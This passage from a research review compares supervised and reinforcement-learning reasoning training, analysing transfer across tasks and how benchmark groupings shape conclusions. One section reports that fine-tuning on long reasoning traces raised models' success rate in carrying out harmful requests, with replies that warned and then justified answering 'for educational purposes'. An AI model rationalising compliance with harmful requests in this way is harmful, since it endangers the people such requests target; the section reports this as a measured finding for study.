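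The index can be misleading. The supervised model without thinking traces lost less on the non-reasoning tests than the one with them (an average relative loss of 45% against 65%). But its index is six times as bad, at −250.2, because the index divides by the improvement in maths, and this model barely improved.

Low starting scores also distort the index. CoQA, where the starting model scored only 10.0, accounts for most of the reinforcement learning model's non-reasoning gain. Without CoQA, the reinforcement learning model's index would be 4.6.

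ACPBench has the same effect on the other-reasoning group. The paper lists an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for supervised training on long traces, but the formula and the scores in the table give 83.9 and 85.7, which puts the supervised model slightly ahead. On the three tests other than ACPBench, the reinforcement learning model gained 26% on average and the supervised model lost about 1%.

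All nine released supervised models that the paper lists have a negative non-reasoning index, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six reinforcement learning models have a positive one. But seven of the nine supervised models started from models that already followed instructions, whereas all six reinforcement learning models started from base models, which can improve on non-reasoning tests just by learning to answer. General-Reasoner avoids this difference because both of its versions started from Qwen3-14B-Base. Its index is 38.9 with reinforcement learning and −56.6 with supervised training, even though its training data covers subjects such as chemistry and business as well as maths.

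### What changed inside the models

Huan and colleagues looked for an explanation in two measurements. The first uses hidden states, the vectors that each layer of a model produces as it reads text. They gave the same questions to a model before and after training and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most, to reduce each layer's hidden states to two coordinates. Averaging these over all the layers gives one point z per model, and the shift is the distance between the points:

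d = ‖z_tuned − z_base‖.

| Training | Shift, maths | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Average non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, long traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning moved the hidden states least in every group. On non-reasoning questions, though, its shift was almost the same as that of the model trained on long traces, which scored 32 points lower. The other supervised model shifted three times as far as the long-trace model but scored higher. The size of the shift therefore doesn't closely track the drop in performance.

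The second measurement compares output probabilities. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) log( P(i) / Q(i) ),

is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. On MATH500, the divergence from the base model was 0.372 for the supervised model without thinking traces and 0.084 for the reinforcement learning model. On IFEval, the figures were 0.283 and 0.019.

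Huan and colleagues also checked how highly the base model ranked each token the trained models wrote. When the prompt asked for a resignation email, 14 of the reinforcement learning model's tokens had a different rank in the base model, compared with 158 of a supervised model's, including several cases of "Wait" and "Hmm". The supervised model had carried its teacher's habit of thinking aloud into a request that didn't need it. A longer reply has more tokens that can shift, though, and a model that copies another's writing will naturally move further from its starting point.

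Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, examined individual features inside two smaller models. They trained with each method for one pass through the same 47,000 maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning used reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, while GRPO used only the final answers. The last column of the table averages five question-answering tests on science, medicine and common sense.

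| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | Five non-maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 26.0 | 20.1 | 38.0 |
| | Supervised | 68.4 | 19.6 | 32.6 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 50.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.0 | 77.6 | 53.7 |
| | Supervised | 69.2 | 30.1 | 40.8 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 55.6 |

The results agree with those of Huan and colleagues. Much of the drop in the larger model's average score comes from CommonsenseQA. Without that test, the average falls only from 47.7 to 43.5.

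To compare the models' insides, Shi and colleagues trained a sparse crosscoder. This is a network that turns the internal activations of several models into one shared list of features, most of them inactive at any moment, and then rebuilds each model's activations from that list. If w_k is the vector that the crosscoder uses to rebuild a model's activations from feature k, the feature's share is

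share(k) = ‖w_k(tuned)‖ / ( ‖w_k(base)‖ + ‖w_k(tuned)‖ ).

A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means only the tuned model uses it. Most features had a share near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised training produced many more features with a share above 0.8, and these appeared early and stayed. Reinforcement learning produced few, and the 50 most distinctive features kept changing until near the end of training.

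The team then looked for features that cause transfer. They collected questions that the reinforcement learning model got right and its base model got wrong, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Switching these features off made the trained models miss 14% to 46% of the collected questions. Amplifying them in the base models led those models to answer 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions correctly.

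Those percentages need careful interpretation. The trained model starts at 100% on these questions and the base model at zero, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. OpenBookQA has four options, so a base model that switched from its wrong answer to another option at random would be right a third of the time. The amplified models were right on 36.3% and 12.5% of these questions. The team doesn't report what happens when it amplifies random features, or whether the base models still answered their other questions correctly.

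### Scores that dip and recover

The supervised models in both experiments trained only briefly. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (supervised fine-tuning) that this explained much of the harm. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long traces from Qwen3-32B, all with correct answers. After one pass of 80 training steps, they saw a similar pattern, with MATH500 up from 77.8 to 90.5 and IFEval down from 64.2 to 54.3.

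They then trained for eight passes and repeated the run with three random seeds. The table gives the average scores along the way.

| Training step | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 |
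| 320 | 94.9 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

Scores on code, science and instructions collapsed within the first pass, then recovered and ended above where they started. The dip coincided with a jump in the average length of the model's answers to IFEval prompts, from 3,700 tokens to 28,300 at step 20. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many answers probably never finished. By step 640 the average was back down to 3,800. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model first learned to write at length and only later learned to use the extra steps.

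Doubling the learning rate, never decaying it, and training for 16 passes over the data instead of eight also lowered scores, even in maths.

The experiments differ in how much training the supervised models received.

| Experiment | Starting model | Problems | Passes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 47,000 | 1.5 | about 140 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B | 47,000 | 1 | about 370 |
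| Ren and colleagues, short | Qwen3-14B-Base | 20,480 | 1 | 80 |
| Ren and colleagues, full | Qwen3-14B-Base | 20,480 | 8 | 640 |

In the full run, the IFEval score rose above its starting value between steps 160 and 320. Huan and colleagues trained their model for fewer steps than that, but on about 70,000 examples, as many as Ren and colleagues' model had seen by step 275, when its IFEval score had nearly recovered.

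Another experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that the number of passes matters more than the number of distinct problems. They trained one model on 2,500 problems eight times and another on 20,000 problems once, so both saw 20,000 examples in 640 steps. The model that repeated its data scored 59.9 on GPQA and the other 46.8. On IFEval they scored 63.4 and 59.8, both below the 64.2 scored before fine-tuning. One or one and a half passes may be too few, however many problems there are.

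A small transfer matrix shows how far the specialists' gains extend. Ren and colleagues trained a second model on 20,480 code problems for the same number of steps.

| Trained on | AIME 2024 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 37.5 |
| Maths | 66.0 | 55.1 |
| Code | 60.3 | 66.9 |

Each specialist did better than the other in its own domain, but the code specialist made 89% of the maths specialist's gain on AIME, and the maths specialist made 60% of the code specialist's gain on LiveCodeBench. The team didn't train a model on both the maths and code data, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have matched the two specialists.

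### Better traces and stronger models

Long training helps only with suitable data. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on four sets of about 20,000 examples. Three sets pair the same maths problems with different answers: long traces, the teacher's final solutions alone, or human-written solutions that are often short and skip steps. The fourth contains long traces from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

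| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Maths, long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Maths, final solutions only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Maths, human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

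Training on the human solutions lowered every score, including those in maths, and training for longer recovered little or none of the loss. A team that used only this dataset would conclude that supervised training doesn't transfer. The style of the human solutions may have contributed as well as their quality, because it differs from how a Qwen model would write.

Countdown is the most surprising case because it teaches almost no mathematics, yet the model fine-tuned on it gained 27 points on AIME and did better on maths than the model trained on final solutions to real maths problems. Ren and colleagues think the student learned procedures, such as trying a step, checking it and backtracking. This fits the suggestion that Cao and colleagues' formula puzzles taught search. The effect depends on the starting model, since the same data moved InternLM2.5-20B only from 53.7 to 54.5 on MATH500.

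The next table shows Qwen3 models of four sizes before and after eight passes through the long maths traces.

| Size | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| 4 billion | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
| 8 billion | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
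| 14 billion | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

Only the largest model improved by a clear margin on all five tests. The smallest model got worse on four of them, including the maths test, and was still writing about 29,000 tokens per coding problem at the end. In one number theory problem, the smallest model found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached its output limit.

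Instruction following didn't always recover, even in larger models. After the full run, InternLM2.5-20B still scored 4 points below its starting value on IFEval, and Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model that gained 36 points on LiveCodeBench, scored 13 points below.

### Findings that still conflict

Training length can explain why IFEval scores fell in one experiment and rose in another, but it can't explain every disagreement, including the one on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains made-up information. The model that Huan and colleagues trained on long traces fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on HaluEval. Ren and colleagues used the same starting model and teacher, and their model rose from 54.7 to 76.0 after a single pass.

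A score of 2.3 on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, so the grading program probably couldn't find an answer in most replies. LiveCodeBench scores also moved in opposite directions, falling 7.8 points in one experiment and rising 4.7 in the other. Ren and colleagues didn't test CoQA or MC-TACO, so nobody has shown that the losses there would reverse with more training.

The two teams also disagree about which method works better. Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on their own maths problems for 640 updates, the same number as in their supervised run. Of the two reward schemes they tried, the better one on AIME 2024 scored 19.7, compared with 66.0 for supervised training. Supervised training also generally scored higher on maths, code, science and exam questions, though the two methods scored similarly on IFEval.

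Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7 on AIME with GRPO after 140 updates. The problems, reward schemes and number of attempts may account for the difference, but a reinforcement learning run that gains five points on AIME is a weak baseline. Ren and colleagues don't claim that supervised training is better in general, because they didn't match the compute used by the two methods and GRPO is sensitive to its settings.

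Shi and colleagues' results conflict less directly. Their models had 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, sizes at which Ren and colleagues found smaller gains on most tests. Longer training might have reversed the losses on science and common sense, since Ren and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model improved greatly on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. But no one has tried longer training on the tests that Shi and colleagues used.

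### Safety got worse as reasoning improved

Ren and colleagues also gave their models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the attack success rate, which is the share of requests a model fully carried out, rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after training on maths with long traces. Training on the same problems with final solutions alone raised it only to 23.3%, so the maths itself was not the main cause.

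The trained models often began with a warning and then justified answering anyway, for instance by stating that the request was "for educational purposes". A program that searches for such phrases flagged 6.3% of the base model's replies, 31.0% after training on final solutions and 67.3% after training on long traces. Across the checkpoints of the long-trace run, this rate had a correlation of 0.979 with the attack success rate. The program flags a reply only if it contains more than two such phrases, which is more likely in longer reasoning, so part of the rise may reflect length alone.

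## How the choice of categories changes the result

Benchmark designers decide which questions to group together, how many groups to make and how much each group counts in the average. These decisions can widen, narrow or reverse the gap between a specialist and a multi-task model, even when the models' answers stay the same.

### The same questions sorted four ways

Mishra and colleagues sorted the questions in Līla along four dimensions: topic, language, format and outside knowledge. A dimension's score is the mean of its task scores. The scores on new datasets include only tasks with a dataset that could be held out for testing, which leaves seven topics, three levels of language, three formats and five kinds of knowledge. Bhāskara, the multi-task model, scored 0.850, 0.384 and 0.557 on the three levels of language, a mean of 0.597. The matching specialists scored 0.330, 0.292 and 0.106,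 a mean of 0.243. The table gives this mean for every dimension, on familiar data and on new datasets.

| Dimension | Specialists, familiar | Bhāskara, familiar | Lead | Specialists, new | Bhāskara, new | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.443 | 0.506 | 0.064 | 0.185 | 0.386 | 0.201 |
| Language | 0.426 | 0.475 | 0.049 | 0.243 | 0.597 | 0.354 |
| Format | 0.368 | 0.542 | 0.175 | 0.403 | 0.547 | 0.144 |
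| Knowledge | 0.325 | 0.390 | 0.065 | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.174 |

Bhāskara leads throughout. On new datasets, its lead when tasks are grouped by language is about two and a half times its lead when they are grouped by format. On familiar data, its lead is largest by format and smallest by language. A reader who saw only the language scores would conclude that broad training hardly matters on familiar data and matters a great deal on new data, while one who saw only the format scores would conclude that it helps about equally on both.

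Single tasks cause much of this effect. Natural language inference accounts for 0.136 of the 0.175 lead in format on familiar data. It drops out of the comparison on new datasets because Līla has only one dataset of that kind. On new datasets, the multiple-choice specialist scored 0.818 and the other two format specialists scored below 0.2, so one task raises the specialists' mean.

Weighting each task equally adds to the effect. Natural language inference has 6,326 of Līla's roughly 134,000 questions, less than 5%, but makes up a fifth of the format average. If each task counted in proportion to its questions, Bhāskara's lead in format on familiar data would fall from 0.175 to about 0.12.

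Some of the spread on new datasets is also due to chance. Mishra and colleagues chose the new datasets at random within each task, so the new questions differ across the four dimensions. On familiar data, the four dimensions cover nearly the same questions, but the leads still range from 0.05 to 0.17.

### Questions that count more than once

The advanced maths and real-world knowledge tasks in Līla consist of the same 746 competition problems and have identical scores. Those problems make up 0.6% of the benchmark but count for almost 9% of the average score on familiar data. The appendix describes real-world knowledge as covering subjects such as epidemic and climate modelling, but the sample question is about how many ways a physics club can choose three officers.

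Geometry and science formulas also have identical scores on new datasets, because both tasks are tested on the same set of geometry questions. The appendix lists this set beside computer science instead, apparently one row too low. GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's code model, scored 0.120 and 0.250 on the set, the same as their scores for science formulas. The geometry and science specialists were trained on different data, yet both scored 0.021, so the paper may report one specialist's result twice.

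The duplicates barely affect the averages. Removing them changes Bhāskara's average lead from 0.086 to 0.087 on familiar data and from 0.210 to 0.208 on new datasets. The duplicates matter more for a count such as 17 wins out of 18, where a repeated test adds an extra win.

The appendix also supports the earlier suspicion that datasets held out for one task stayed in the training data for another. At least eight of the 11 datasets held out for the topic tests appear in the training lists for language, format or knowledge. One of them is the calculus set, on which Bhāskara did surprisingly well. It is in the training lists for generated answers and for maths formulas. Unless Mishra and colleagues removed such datasets before training Bhāskara, this overlap would help explain its calculus score.

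The algebra result gives some reason for caution about this explanation, because Bhāskara scored only 0.007 on the two held-out algebra datasets even though both also appear in other training lists. But the model may be unable to learn these datasets, since Mishra and colleagues' dataset-by-dataset results show fine-tuned GPT-Neo scoring only 0.006 and 0.005 on them.

The geometry set is the best remaining evidence for Bhāskara, because it appears in none of the training lists. Bhāskara scored 0.250 on it and the specialist 0.021. The check against the training lists is incomplete, though, because the appendix gives number theory and complex language the same list of datasets. That can't be right, since GPT-3 averaged 0.154 on the new datasets in one category and 0.413 on those in the other.

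Training collections also count some datasets more than once. Chanda and colleagues built their mixtures from 309 tasks, but these cover far fewer than 309 kinds of problem. Eighteen of the tasks are nine reasoning datasets with two prompts each, and another 15 are three versions of one reading test with five prompts each. T0's collection supplies 193 of the tasks, so giving each task an equal share makes that collection 62% of the training data.

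The same dataset can also give different results under another prompt. BoolQ, RTE and COPA appear in both the FLAN collection and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Chanda and colleagues' method gave some weight to 40 of the 63 FLAN tasks but only two of the 17 from the SuperGLUE group. They report that the SuperGLUE prompts transferred least.

### Categories that resemble each other

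FLAN's test removes a whole category from training, but that isn't enough if a similar category remains. Paraphrase detection (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing) is very similar to inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from the other), so Wei and colleagues left the paraphrase datasets out of training when they tested inference, and vice versa.

They treated reading comprehension in the same way. One of their 12 groups combines reading comprehension with commonsense. When they tested that group, they removed the ordinary reading and commonsense groups from training, and when they tested either of those, they removed the combined group. In the experiment on breadth, they held out three groups for testing and excluded the paraphrase and combined groups as too similar to those three, leaving seven for training.

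Wei and colleagues judged similarity by hand and didn't measure how much higher the scores would have been without the extra exclusions. The OPT-IML results suggest the difference could be several points, since the gain from tuning was about six points larger when related datasets stayed in the training mixture.

Even strict exclusion applies to datasets, not to the skills a model practises. For each dataset, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates, up to three of which reversed the task, so a sentiment dataset might ask the model to write a film review. A model tuned on sentiment analysis had therefore also practised some writing.

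Chanda and colleagues use a different criterion, counting leakage only when a benchmark's own questions or answers appear in the training data. Their training pool includes AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps. Both exercise the multi-step reasoning that BIG-Bench Hard requires, but they consider this overlap normal in general-purpose tuning.

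Chanda and colleagues note that the training data for a scaled-up successor to FLAN excluded MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and 44 tasks related to MMLU.

Searching the training data for copies of test questions is enough to show that a model's scores don't come from memorisation. Researchers need something like FLAN's rule to show that a model handles a category it never trained on, because it can learn a skill from a neighbouring category without seeing any test questions.

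Chanda and colleagues checked 6,072,160 examples from their pool against six benchmarks. They looked for exact copies, ignoring capitals and punctuation, then for shared runs of 13 tokens, and finally for paraphrases and translations. The table gives their counts for exact copies and shared runs.

| Benchmark | Questions | Exact copies | Questions sharing a 13-token run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
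| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 0 | 30 | 0.5% |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| IFEval | 541 | 0 | 5 | 0.9% |
| MATH, hardest level | 1,324 | 0 | 275 | 20.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0 | 112 | 0.9% |
| MuSR | 756 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

Chanda and colleagues don't treat the 275 MATH questions as confirmed leaks, because a shared run of text can come from a common template or a standard mathematical expression. They leave those cases for further checking.

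Even if MATH questions had leaked, that wouldn't explain their main result. Without MATH, their mixture's lead over equal shares for Qwen3.5-9B grows from 11.4 to 13.4 points. The competing mixtures drew on the same pool, so they had the same chance of containing leaked questions.

Dates provide another check. T0's collection came out in October 2021, two years before the questions in GPQA, IFEval and MuSR were written. Neither check covers the base models' pretraining text, which may contain any benchmark published before that text was collected.

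### Which categories a benchmark includes

A benchmark's mix of categories can determine which model looks like the better general reasoner. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of the original 23 tasks with a harder one that requires similar reasoning. They compared GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

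The next table shows accuracy on eight of the tasks. The top four involve formal operations, and the bottom four involve commonsense, causation or humour.

| Task | What the model does | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Counts items in a very long list | 6.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 |
| Temporal Sequences | Finds a meeting time in several calendars | 0.0 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Applies newly defined operations | 5.5 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
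| Buggy Tables | Repairs a damaged table and calculates from it | 0.5 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| Disambiguation QA | Works out what a pronoun refers to | 51.7 | 58.3 | 6.6 |
| Causal Understanding | Judges what caused an event | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Cartoon captions | Picks the funniest caption | 23.0 | 16.0 | −7.0 |
| SARC Triples | Spots sarcasm in three online replies | 38.5 | 24.0 | −14.5 |

o3-mini leads GPT-4o by an average of 69.6 points on the four formal tasks, while GPT-4o leads by an average of 3.7 on the other four. Across all 23 tasks, o3-mini leads by 31.5 points because formal problems make up much of the benchmark. On a test that mixed only these two groups of four, o3-mini would lead if formal tasks made up more than about 5% of the questions.

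The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, so the gains can't be credited to that training alone. Some scores near zero may also come from unfinished answers. Kazemi and colleagues found that models scoring below chance had usually reached their output limit or started producing degenerate text before giving an answer.

The type of average matters as well. Kazemi and colleagues rank models by an adjusted harmonic mean, which for K tasks with accuracies a₁ to a_K is

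score = K / Σ 1/(a_k + 1).

Adding 1 to each accuracy avoids dividing by zero in the harmonic mean. Very low scores dominate the sum of reciprocals, so a model that fails a few tasks completely can rank below one that is mediocre at everything. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, has a higher ordinary mean over the 23 tasks than Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash (35.2 against 24.4) but a lower harmonic mean (6.8 against 9.8). R1's zeros on two tasks account for 59% of its sum.

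Kazemi and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean because they want a general reasoner to be competent at everything. This is a reasonable aim, but the ordinary mean would be more useful to someone who never needs the two tasks that R1 failed.

How a category is built also affects its difficulty. Kazemi and colleagues revised each task until two reference models, both from Google's Gemini family, scored below 70% on it. Their early version of Boolean Expressions, which asks whether a logical formula is true, was too easy because one model solved it by writing a line of Python. They then replaced some of the true-or-false values with sentences, such as one saying that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The task kept its name, but it now requires some factual knowledge as well as logic.

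### Problems with several labels

*GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses categories that overlap by design. It contains 365 problems that need only school-level knowledge, plus three variants of each, sorted into eight kinds of challenge. Nearly 70% of the problems have two or more labels. For instance, a puzzle about five strangers' ages, clothes and home countries can require both keeping track of constraints and working through cases. If one category's label were removed from the training data, many of its problems would remain there under another label.

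Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.8%, the highest of the 26 models tested. Newer models have since replaced most of them, so this figure describes early 2026. For two model families, the test included both a version that reasons at length and a chat version that doesn't.

| Category | DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | Qwen3-Max, chat | Qwen3-Max, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex constraints | 40.7 | 57.1 | 52.0 | 59.4 |
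| Branching and enumeration | 46.9 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| Space and time | 26.1 | 45.1 | 33.2 | 51.4 |
| Recursion and backtracking | 50.3 | 64.9 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| Semantic interference | 37.1 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| Implicit information | 29.6 | 52.3 | 48.1 | 60.0 |
| Optimal strategy | 22.5 | 48.3 | 40.8 | 48.3 |
| Probability and uncertainty | 35.2 | 53.4 | 47.7 | 53.4 |
| Overall | 37.6 | 54.9 | 48.5 | 57.2 |

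Scores changed least in both families on semantic interference, where the rules contradict common sense or the problem contains misleading information. The DeepSeek model gained 12.1 points there and the Qwen model lost 1.5. DeepSeek gained most on optimal strategy (25.8 points, compared with 7.5 for Qwen), while Qwen gained most on space and time (18.2 points, compared with 19.0 for DeepSeek). A benchmark heavy in spatial problems would therefore make reasoning look about equally useful to both, while one heavy in strategy problems would make it look much more useful to DeepSeek.

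Overall rankings also hide differences between categories. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first overall but leads in only three of the eight categories. Its lead over Gemini 3 Flash is 2.0 points overall, but 0.5 points if each category counts equally. Flash scores higher on probability, 60.2% to 54.5%. These scores are consistent with a total of 88 questions in the category, so the gap would be five questions. Some questions in the category are variants of one another, which makes the gap even weaker evidence that Flash is better at probability.

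Liu and colleagues contrast these scores with near-perfect results on maths and physics benchmarks, and conclude that models' reasoning depends heavily on the domain. But they had removed problems that the strongest models solved easily, which weakens the comparison. Applying the same filter to school mathematics would also produce low scores.

### Whether the categories name real skills

All of these comparisons assume that a model can learn a category as a unit. *RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extracted what each of 13,427 papers about benchmarks was meant to measure. Merging duplicates left 9,576 concepts, which it grouped into 182 categories and 13 broader families, such as reasoning, coding, safety and factuality.

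They then looked for these groups inside 12 language models. They took 44,387 texts from public benchmarks, covering 94 of the categories, and recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of each text. They averaged these states within each benchmark, then across the benchmarks in each category, to get one vector per category. Sorting the 94 vectors by similarity gave between 4 and 15 natural groups, depending on the model.

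These groups had little in common with the 13 families. Li and colleagues found adjusted Rand index values from 0.05 to 0.13, where about 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings. Vectors for mathematics, code and multilingual tasks often formed separate clusters, while those for reasoning, factuality, social understanding and safety were mixed together.

Results were somewhat better for individual categories. For 16 categories with enough benchmarks, the team split the benchmarks into two halves and tried to match each category's vector from one half with the same category's vector from the other. The match was right 20.6% of the time with one benchmark on each side and 33.9% with three, compared with 6.25% by chance. Benchmarks with the same label are therefore more alike than random ones, but the label is a poor guide to which benchmarks a model represents similarly.

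Shared vocabulary accounts for part of the similarity. In a harder version with all 94 categories, comparing hidden states gave the right match 12.0% of the time, while comparing word and two-word frequencies, without a language model, gave it 10.1% of the time.

A model's hidden state after it reads a question doesn't necessarily reveal the skill needed to answer it. Questions that look different can require the same procedure, which may be why training on the number game Countdown raised scores on competition maths in Ren and colleagues' study.

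The similarity measure behind Chanda and colleagues' mixtures uses the specialists' behaviour instead. For tasks i and j it is

S(i,j) = ½ [ mean over j's examples of log(P_i / P_j) + mean over i's examples of log(P_j / P_i) ],

where P_i is the probability that the specialist for task i gives to the correct answer. S is near zero when each specialist predicts the other's answers almost as well as its own, and strongly negative when it can't. The 206 tasks that received weight in the final mixture mostly had values near zero with one another. The 103 that received none were strongly negative with almost everything.

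The 15 tasks with the most weight span several of the usual categories. Most involve reading comprehension or question answering, but they also include solving linear equations and judging how similar two sentences are. The measure depends on answer format as well as skill, since a specialist that has learned to give one-word answers will assign a low probability to a paragraph-long answer. It also takes a lot of computation, because the team had to train 309 specialists and run 95,481 evaluations.

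### What a fair comparison should report

Categories will always involve some judgement, but researchers can publish enough detail for readers to see how much depends on it. A comparison between specialists and a broad model should include:

- The full transfer matrix, with the starting model's scores and the chance level for each column, so that others can regroup the results.
- The grouping chosen before testing and the size of the lead under at least one other reasonable grouping. For Līla's new datasets, this would mean reporting a lead of between 0.14 and 0.35 instead of only the average of 0.21.
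- The number of questions and separate datasets behind each category score, and the questions that appear in more than one category.
- Every dataset each model trained on, checked against the tests of all the categories, along with any similar categories left out of training.
- Results of a search for leaked questions, covering exact copies, long shared passages and paraphrases.
- The share of answers that the grading program could not read or that the model never finished.
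- Separate averages for the specialist's own category and for the others, since the mean over all of them mixes two different results, as it did for the specialists trained by reinforcement learning.
- The starting model, the number of training examples and the variation between repeated training runs.

The separate averages also let readers apply the results to their own mix of questions. Suppose a specialist beats the broad model by h points in its own category and trails it by a points elsewhere. If a share w of the questions comes from the specialist's category, the specialist wins when

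w > a / (h + a).

In the invented example with three categories, the arithmetic specialist leads by 15 points on arithmetic and trails by an average of 23.5 points on the other two categories, so it is the better choice only when more than 61% of the questions are arithmetic. The same formula can compare two specialists. Ren and colleagues' maths specialist led their code specialist by 5.7 points on AIME and trailed it by 11.8 on LiveCodeBench, so it would score higher overall only on a mixture of the two benchmarks with more than 67% maths questions.
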